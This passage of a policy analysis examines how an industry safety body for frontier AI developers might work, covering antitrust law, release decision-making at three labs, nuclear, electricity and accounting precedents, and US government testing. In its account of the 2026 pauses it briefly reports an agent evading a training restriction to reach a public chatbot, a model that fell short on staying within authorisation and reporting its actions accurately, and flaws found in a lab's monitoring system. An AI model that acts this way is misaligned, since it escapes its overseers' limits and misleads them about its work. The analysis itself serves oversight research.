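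On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, mainly through the public endorsements of Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the complaint also cites a July statement by senior laboratory staff calling on governments to support a global slowdown of automated AI development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for an exemption.

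The public record makes this a difficult case for the subscribers. Executives who praise an essay haven't necessarily agreed on what each company will do, and Amodei was asking for permission to have conversations that he thought the law might forbid. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. But even a weak suit costs money to defend, and it may lead lawyers to advise executives against discussing pacing at all.

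### Guidance, review letters and legislation since September

By early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published guidance on safety cooperation among AI developers, and no business review letter on the subject has become public. The Justice Department did issue a nine-page memo about AI on 3 December. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo explains how the department expects companies to handle AI and comply with existing law, including through rigorous internal controls.

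More may come from the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force's remit includes guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, and Woodward co-chairs it as Associate Attorney General. That remit could cover agreements among rivals, but the announced aims focus on misuse.

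Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption. NDTV Profit reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempted theft by Chinese companies. It would therefore strengthen protection for cooperation that is already the safest legally, and would apparently do little for pacing. The proposal doesn't appear to have passed, and like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

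Most antitrust specialists seem content without an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most respondents opposed one, but many welcomed guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that once officials could excuse a loss of competition for the sake of safety, they would be asked to do the same for many other social goals. The published answers are a selection from invited contributors, so they are a better guide to the range of expert opinion than to how common each view is.

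The White House accord calls on rivals to agree on standards, but a president's encouragement does not exempt them from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and supported their programme to keep gasoline prices up. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programme.

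Congress has sometimes let the executive approve joint action in advance. The Defense Production Act, which Congress must renew periodically, can give firms a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The federal government used the Act in 2020 to let rival companies coordinate medical supplies. Applying it to AI would require a finding of a threat to national defence and an administration that wanted a slowdown. President Trump has publicly rejected a slowdown.

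### What a coordinating body can safely do

The table applies these rules to the tasks that a private consortium might take on.

| Task | Position under present law | What adds risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports | Fairly secure | Prices, customers or launch dates in the same message |
| Publishing a voluntary test | Fairly secure | Members drafting it to exclude a competitor |
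| Qualifying auditors | Probably lawful | Rejecting auditors without reasons; rivals fixing what auditors earn |
| Requiring members to pass a test before release | Uncertain | A weak technical basis, or delays longer than the safety work needs |
| Organising a refusal to deal with firms that fail | Risky | Control over cloud computing or another essential service |
| Setting fixed delays or limits on training | Probably unlawful without legislation | Applying them whatever the tests find |

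Rival firms that pay auditors from a common fund may be fixing prices if they agree on the auditors' fees, even if their aim is to keep the auditors honest. The coordinating body could lower this risk by having independent directors set the fees. Embedded evaluators raise less difficulty because each firm can contract with them separately.

Legal uncertainty weakens a coordinating body even when no one sues. In the four-firm example, each company gained 3 units when all four shared their results. If a company's lawyers valued the antitrust risk at more than 3 units, it would stay out, even if a court would have approved the arrangement. Felstead likewise argues that unfounded fears can deter useful cooperation as effectively as justified ones. The agencies have done little to ease these fears, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.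 In March 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted to make the department's guidance clearer, according to Eichelberger's *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that a month later he also warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration. By September Woodward was running the division, though the president had named a nominee to lead it in July.

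Careful lawyers will probably limit the body's meetings to technical subjects, and launch dates will be among the first things they remove from an agenda. That makes it harder to arrange the 30 days of pre-release testing that Hassabis proposed, because the testers have to know when each model is due. The body's own staff could collect each firm's launch dates in confidence, without passing them to rivals.

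Uncertainty about the law also gives a firm an excuse not to share an embarrassing result. It can say its antitrust lawyers object, and the coordinating body can't easily tell whether the concern is real. A review letter covering the exchange would remove that excuse, which may be one reason to request a letter even if the body's own lawyers think the law is already clear.

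## Influence over a firm's chief executive, board and safety staff

If antitrust lawyers keep launch dates off the agenda of joint meetings, a coordinating body has to approach each firm separately. It must make its case to the people who can hold back a release, and those people differ from firm to firm.

### Who has the final say on a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advises on releases, to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised revision of these rules.

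OpenAI's board can reverse the leaders' decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. Sam Altman left that committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. In Europe, the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary oversee the same risks, according to OpenAI.

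Formal power over a chief executive can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who dismissed him then left the board. A director who wants to stop a release therefore needs some support from staff and investors as well as a vote.

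At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only for a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' conduct. The Trust has no general veto over releases. It could appoint directors willing to dismiss the chief executive, but that could take too long to stop a launch due in three weeks.

Since 29 April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the trustees' approval for the reviewers it selects (Anthropic, 2026). A chief executive who wanted a lenient reviewer would therefore have to persuade the trustees first. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the points where executives, directors or trustees can block a major advance are among the policy's more important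 parts. But he notes that the company can change the text at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust it.

Google has published less about who makes safety decisions. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous capability: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which would prevail if they disagreed. Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, have authority over all three. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the shareholder votes, so together they can replace the directors.

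| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the leadership | Safety staff and the officer responsible for the policy | Internal safety councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and the responsible officer; board and Trust as well in some cases | Internal councils and senior executives |
| Who can overrule them | Board; its safety committee can halt a release | Board; the Trust indirectly, by choosing directors | Google's chief executive; Alphabet's board |
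| Who chooses outside reviewers | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval for Risk Reports | Google |

No coordinating body appears in the table. An outside organisation can affect a decision only by persuading someone listed there, or by making it damaging for them to ignore its advice.

### Routes to the people who decide

Suppose an evaluator reports to the firm with the worrying test result that its safeguards are inadequate. If the report goes to the head of safety, the directors may see only a one-line summary. If it is addressed to the board, the directors see the full argument, and there is a record that they received it, which could matter in a later lawsuit. OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's Trust and the board committees planned under the White House accord could all receive such reports.

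The leaders can respond by narrowing the evaluator's task, as OpenAI did with METR's alignment assessment in November. An evaluator hired only to test whether customers can misuse a model has little to tell directors about what the model does inside the company. A coordinating body that wrote standard terms for evaluators could require any change of scope to go to the board.

Chief executives also put pressure on one another. Altman matched Dario Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators within hours, probably partly because refusing would have looked bad. Axios reported that by August all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed a letter about it. The pressure to stop work was weaker. After OpenAI announced a pause in training that month, Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic may have been right, but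 nobody outside the company could verify this that week. A chief executive can also decline to take part, as Mark Zuckerberg has, or leave a body whose other members have become too demanding.

Staff seconded to a firm give a coordinating body a view of daily work that the firm's executives may not have. METR's employees at Anthropic can hear about a problem from the engineer who found it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company, to keep them independent. Firms can also lend specialists to a coordinating body, and a specialist who returns after a year may bring back stricter habits.

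A firm's leaders can limit a coordinating body's influence over them by choosing who takes part. They can send a policy officer with no say over releases to a working group, or appoint their own outside advisers. OpenAI did the latter in December 2025, when it announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. The council may give excellent technical advice, but OpenAI chooses its members.

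Professional norms can influence safety staff even when nobody from the coordinating body is there. A civil engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge can appeal to standards that other engineers share. If AI evaluators had comparable standards, an employee could refuse to sign off a rushed test without seeming merely difficult. Anthropic gave its staff some protection of this kind in February 2026, when it expanded the channels for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

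But leaders control the budgets, jobs and reporting lines that make such norms effective. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launch decisions. It could do that, but it also makes one executive responsible for both advancing research and slowing it down.

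The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson denied this and listed research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams handle these subjects, but they disagree about whether a single team still exists. An outside body therefore has more people to persuade, and perhaps nobody below Jain sees all the risks together.

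A chief executive who dislikes a coordinating body can also withdraw the firm's funding from it. If all members paid equal fees, losing one would cost the Frontier Model Forum, which has about six, around a sixth of its fee income, and would cost SAFA, which has three founders, a third. A body's staff may therefore avoid the criticism most likely to provoke a withdrawal.

A coordinating body may have more influence through findings that safety staff can cite than through direct advice to the chief executive. An engineer who thinks a weakness in a model calls for another month of testing has to argue against a launch date and a sales forecast. If an outside laboratory has published a result about that weakness, the engineer can cite it instead of relying on personal judgement. OpenAI's framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to seek independent expert opinions, and employees can request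 a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations. Both provisions allow outside evidence into the process, although the group does not have to seek any.

A firm's leaders can prevent outside testers from producing this evidence by denying them access. For example, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, Anthropic's staff lost an outside result they could have cited in the release decision. Public test methods partly solve this problem, because staff can run them without giving outsiders access.

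### The nuclear industry's institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has used nearly all of these routes for decades. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. A valve of the same type had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. That crew recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

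The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company that operated a nuclear plant joined. Its first head, Dennis Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO's early years, describes how Wilkinson and other navy veterans brought the nuclear navy's strict idea of professional conduct to the institute.

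INPO sends a team of about 15 to 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks, every one to two years. The team includes INPO staff and specialists on loan from other utilities. They spend much of the visit watching people work, such as an operator responding to an alarm or a maintenance crew opening a pump. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. The utility writes back with what it plans to do, and the next team checks whether it did it.

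These visits had a limited effect at first. Rees found that some executives left nuclear operations to their subordinates and treated INPO's recommendations as advice. In the mid-1980s INPO began giving each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. Zack Pate, who had succeeded Wilkinson, showed each utility's grades by name at an annual meeting in Atlanta, in a session for chief executives only. The executive of a badly run plant sat among about 50 peers who could see the grade and had reason to be angry about it.

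They had reason to be angry because one utility's accident could cost all of them money. The utilities own a mutual insurance company that covers damage to their plants, so they share its losses. The insurer has required INPO membership for cover, and INPO's grades affect the premiums. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill pointed out this link in 2011 when it recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes every reactor's owner contribute if damage to the public from an accident anywhere exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. In August 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, so the owner of four reactors could owe $252 million for an accident at another company's plant.

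Besides worrying about money, the executives expected that another serious accident would turn the public against nuclear power and lead regulators to close well-run plants along with bad ones. The title of Rees's book refers to this shared risk.

### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of INPO's authority was at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's evaluators had criticised the plant for years, and the company's headquarters had done little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, received an allegation that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. Its investigators found that operators had also played video games and read magazines while responsible for a running reactor. On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down the plant.

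The company drew up a recovery plan that focused on the operators and managers at the plant. The NRC found the plan inadequate because it dealt too little with the failings of corporate management. Pate was harsher, writing to the company in January 1988 that its approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and was unlikely to change soon. INPO pressed its criticism on the board of directors as well as on management, describing the operators' conduct as an embarrassment to the industry and the nation.

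This criticism was harder to dismiss than criticism from an environmental group or a government inspector with no experience of running a plant, because it came from an organisation that the company helped to fund and that other utilities' executives governed. The directors also knew that the plant was earning nothing while the company bought replacement electricity. Within months the company's president resigned and its chairman, James Everett, announced that he would retire early. The board hired a new chief executive from outside, and he brought in new leaders for the nuclear division.

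The NRC also kept up its own pressure. In August 1988 it proposed fining the company $1.25 million, and it also fined individual operators. It didn't let the first of the two reactors restart until spring 1989, after two years of lost production.

The affair is evidence, as Rees says, that an industry body can influence a company's board. But INPO had known about Peach Bottom's weaknesses for years, and the directors replaced the company's leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant, which made inaction expensive. INPO's part was probably to persuade the directors that retraining the operators wouldn't be enough and that the executives who reported to the board were at fault.

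INPO's earlier warnings also stayed confidential, so the plant's neighbours could not act on them. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak openly to evaluators, and the industry has defended it firmly. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the regulator withhold from the public safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns at the average American reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to about one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules and the utilities rebuilt their training programmes in the same period, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO's evaluators also miss problems. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO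 and the NRC had both inspected the plant while the damage was growing.

### How far the comparison holds

American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so customers in Philadelphia couldn't switch to a safer supplier in Chicago. State regulators also usually let a utility recover reasonable safety spending through its rates. An executive could admit a weakness in front of 50 peers without losing customers to them. AI firms compete for customers. If SAFA showed the heads of Anthropic and Google a low grade for an OpenAI model, their sales teams would soon use it to their advantage, even if the rules forbade them to mention it.

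The nuclear industry provides a partial test of how much monopoly mattered. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that went through this change with reactors that didn't, and found no evidence that safety deteriorated. Some measures improved. One explanation is that an unplanned shutdown costs the owner more when electricity sells at market prices, so the owner takes more care to avoid one.

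INPO therefore survived competition, but the competition was mild. A power company sells the same electricity as its neighbours and gains little from starting a reactor a month before they do, whereas an AI developer that launches first may win customers who stay for years. Safety and reliable operation in a nuclear plant also often require the same maintenance, but the safety measures that delay an AI launch don't necessarily prevent the interruptions that cost the developer money.

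The lack of a regulator is a bigger obstacle. When Pate wrote his letter, the NRC had closed the plant and would decide when it reopened. No American agency has comparable standing power over a frontier model, so directors who receive a critical report from SAFA could ignore it without risking two years of lost revenue. INPO's staff also expected the NRC to become stricter if INPO failed, which gave the utilities a reason to listen to them. AI executives may also fear future laws, but that fear is probably weaker than the utilities' was after Three Mile Island, because the president has publicly rejected a slowdown.

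An incident at one AI firm can harm the others to some extent. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, brought political attention to the whole industry. But developers have no mutual insurer, and no law makes Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI. A scandal at one firm can even help its rivals by driving customers to them. If an insurance pool made the leading developers each cover part of the others' losses, their chief executives would have a financial reason to insist that every firm earn good safety grades.

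The small number of AI firms could both strengthen and weaken SAFA's influence over their chief executives. A handful of chief executives who know one another may feel criticism more keenly than 50 who meet once a year. But SAFA would risk losing a large share of its budget each time it criticised a founder, whereas INPO could offend a single utility with little financial risk because each utility paid only a small share of its budget.

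### The decisions behind the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 began immediately after the Hugging Face attack. The company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

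OpenAI said it based its 7 August warning about Astra's cyber capabilities on several days of internal tests and some expert assessments. The company then added stricter controls and delayed the model. The White House appears to have had no part in that decision, since an official told Axios that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

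In its published accounts, OpenAI does not say who ordered the pauses. Under its framework, Altman or someone he had designated would have had the authority. The executives who explained the decision came from research and safety. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters that teams could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI also decided when the requirements had been met. It reported that it restarted the large run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments.

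OpenAI's own rule to halt development at the Critical level seems to have mattered, because safety staff could cite it as a published promise. OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but admitted that the incident had made them more urgent (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

Outsiders probably had more influence on OpenAI's safeguards than on its decision to pause. METR and Redwood Research, for example, were finding flaws in its monitoring system that summer. After the attack, safety experts also published a letter calling for coordinated pacing between countries, and OpenAI adopted its terms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". No such tool was available in August, and OpenAI paused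 alone.

OpenAI also gave its own employees more power to stop individual runs. Under the August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

An agent tested those arrangements on 20 September when it got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was in the most serious class, staff took far longer to act than the rules allowed. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. An embedded evaluator could have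 asked why the run went on for so long, but OpenAI did not sign its agreements with METR, Apollo Research and the others until November.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September, also began with internal tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users accurately what it had done. The model was less likely than its predecessors to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether Jain, Altman or a committee made the final decision. Whoever made it accepted a setback for the company the day before its annual conference for developers.

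In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls OpenAI's decision "seemingly unilateral". He thinks it was right, but that a private company shouldn't have been the one to make it. He notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that rivals might take advantage of the delay. Britain's AI Security Institute published a critical report on the same day, but it had tested GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The report may have strengthened the case for caution inside OpenAI, though nothing in the public record shows that it led to the decision.

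Anthropic's pause in late November looks similar. Anthropic explains that its policy has stated explicitly since April that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. The chief executive therefore didn't need a finding from the Trust or an outside reviewer to pause.

METR had employees inside Anthropic by then and may well have discussed the risks with the people involved. But its published view gave the company little reason to stop. According to Zvi, METR had questioned the method behind Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor SAFA is known to have had a part in the decision.

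## How these bodies gain and lose ground to government agencies

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could press the Philadelphia Electric Company's directors because a federal agency had already closed their plant. Agencies can also overrule a private body or take over its work. The American electricity and accounting industries both regulated themselves for decades, until disasters prompted Congress to act. It gave the electricity industry's body legal force but replaced the accountants' system with a new regulator.

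### Electricity: voluntary standards become law

In November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Federal officials proposed a law to give themselves authority over the grid's reliability, but it didn't pass. In 1968 the utilities formed what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). NERC wrote operating rules but could not fine a company that ignored them, so it relied on pressure from other utilities.

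That pressure weakened in the 1990s, when competition gave utilities less reason to spend money on preventing blackouts at neighbouring utilities. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, a panel convened by NERC and a task force of the Department of Energy both concluded that the rules had to be compulsory. NERC then spent years asking Congress for a law. The proposal stalled repeatedly, usually because it was part of a larger energy bill that Congress couldn't agree on.

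On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without the operators noticing. Three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and the outage spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. The task force's first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, with penalties.

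Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC in 2006 and then approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC submitted, most of which grew out of its voluntary rules. The approved standards became enforceable in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

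NERC gained power over the utilities and lost some of its independence from the government. FERC can reject NERC's draft of a reliability standard or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write a standard itself. In 2010 FERC made NERC change its procedures because they allowed members to vote down a standard that FERC had ordered. In March 2014, eleven months after gunmen shot at a substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, although its standards often take years.

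### Accounting: peer review gives way to a federal board

In the 1970s, after a series of corporate scandals, congressional investigators accused the large accounting firms of being too close to the companies they audited. The profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with a system of peer review. Firms that joined had another accounting firm examine their procedures every three years. A Public Oversight Board of respected outsiders monitored the system, but the profession paid for it. In 1978 Representative John Moss introduced a bill to create a federal regulator for auditors, but it failed.

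No large audit firm ever failed a peer review. In January 2000, an investigation ordered by the SEC found more than 8,000 breaches of the auditor independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, many by staff who owned shares in clients. The SEC wanted the Public Oversight Board to check the other large firms, but the AICPA's section for public-company auditors refused to pay for the work.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. A month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, published Deloitte's peer review, which had found Andersen's quality controls adequate. The Public Oversight Board voted to disband after the SEC's chairman proposed a new private body without consulting it.

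Even then a strong law was not certain. The House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, but in June the telephone company WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting. The Senate passed a tougher bill 97 to 0, and by the end of July the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's five members, and companies with traded shares pay for most of it through a compulsory fee. Its staff inspect the largest accounting firms every year. In 2023 they found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the auditors did not have enough evidence for their opinion. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

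The PCAOB has since faced attempts to merge it into the SEC. In 2020, President Trump proposed the merger in his budget. House Republicans included a similar measure in their 2025 budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong there. That July, the SEC's chairman asked the PCAOB's chair to resign, and she did. Supporters of a merger argue that the two agencies duplicate each other's work. Opponents fear that the inspectors would leave and that the SEC would let inspections lapse.

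### Why Congress kept one body and replaced the other

In both industries, Congress acted after a disaster and used existing proposals. FirstEnergy had ignored NERC's rules, so investigators blamed the lack of penalties, whereas Enron's collapse discredited the peer reviewers who had passed Andersen.

Expertise also helped NERC. FERC had few grid engineers in 2003 and no authority in Ontario, whereas NERC already worked on both sides of the border. The SEC employed many accountants and had supervised company accounts since the 1930s, so Congress needed the accounting profession's help much less.

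Who funded these bodies also mattered. The AICPA could withhold funding for Public Oversight Board inquiries it disliked. Since 2007, electricity customers have paid for NERC through a charge that FERC approves, so a utility that dislikes an investigation can't cut off NERC's funding.

SAFA could gain or lose ground to government after a disaster. If a developer ignored a SAFA standard and caused a disaster, legislators would have a reason to make the standard compulsory. But they would have a reason to replace SAFA with a government office if a SAFA-qualified auditor had just approved the developer's controls. The current government office is much weaker than the SEC was in 2002.

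### CAISI's short history

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. CAISI's new tasks included developing voluntary standards and examining foreign models for hidden weaknesses.

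Testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and confirmed that it had renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or no safeguards, and the agreements allow classified testing with specialists from other agencies, which a private body would find hard to match.

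CAISI is skilled but has little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, because no law requires companies or departments to listen to it. The White House removed one director in April 2026, after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The office has a new name again, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president now wants officials to call AI "super intelligence".

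AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer, which also counts a loan, puts this year's total at about $15 million, or roughly a sixth of the British figure. Either amount is a small fraction of what FINRA spends on overseeing brokers. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members of the House science committee wanted more, but a procedural rule prevented them from exceeding another committee's ceiling.

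NIST also runs a consortium for companies, universities and other groups, where firms could in principle have agreed on tests. It grew to about 280 members, but NIST has published no record of its meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. That may be one reason the leading developers have preferred smaller bodies of their own.

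### From the June order to the August framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier systems. The White House responded with an executive order on 2 June, after the president withdrew an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

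The order sets up a classified procedure for measuring a model's cyber abilities. If a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", the government asks its developer for up to 30 days to examine it before other trusted partners get access. The developer may refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money, left "covered frontier model" undefined, and would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part.

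The order also moved authority within the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, helps set the classified threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, and suggests that federally funded research centres check its work. The order gives a smaller role to NIST, CAISI's parent.

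On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model without any licensing law by placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public derivative, Fable 5. Coleman (2026) explains in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers worldwide to comply. Amazon had reportedly told officials how a user could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic agreed to strengthen Fable's filters and work with officials on security, and Fable returned on 1 July. Mythos returned only for selected American organisations.

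CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls created one anyway, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. The think tank often criticizes the president, though it concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the system "de facto licensing", so the description doesn't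 depend on party.

Hassabis published his proposal for an industry-funded standards body on 14 July, while officials were still writing the framework that the June order required. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commented on a draft, and the White House finished the framework by its August deadline without publishing it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies reviewed it at the White House on 4 August.

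Outsiders know about the framework from people familiar with that meeting. It reportedly covers closed models with the most advanced capabilities that present a risk to national security (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Under it, companies should submit a model when it is close to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's staff would have limited access to it. The limit on staff access could restrict the use of unreleased models inside a company, which few earlier proposals had addressed.

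The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, and their developers disagree about whether this helps them. It spares them a review, but customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Such questions are hard to settle because the thresholds and the criteria for becoming a trusted partner are kept secret from smaller firms.

### The draft order that stalled

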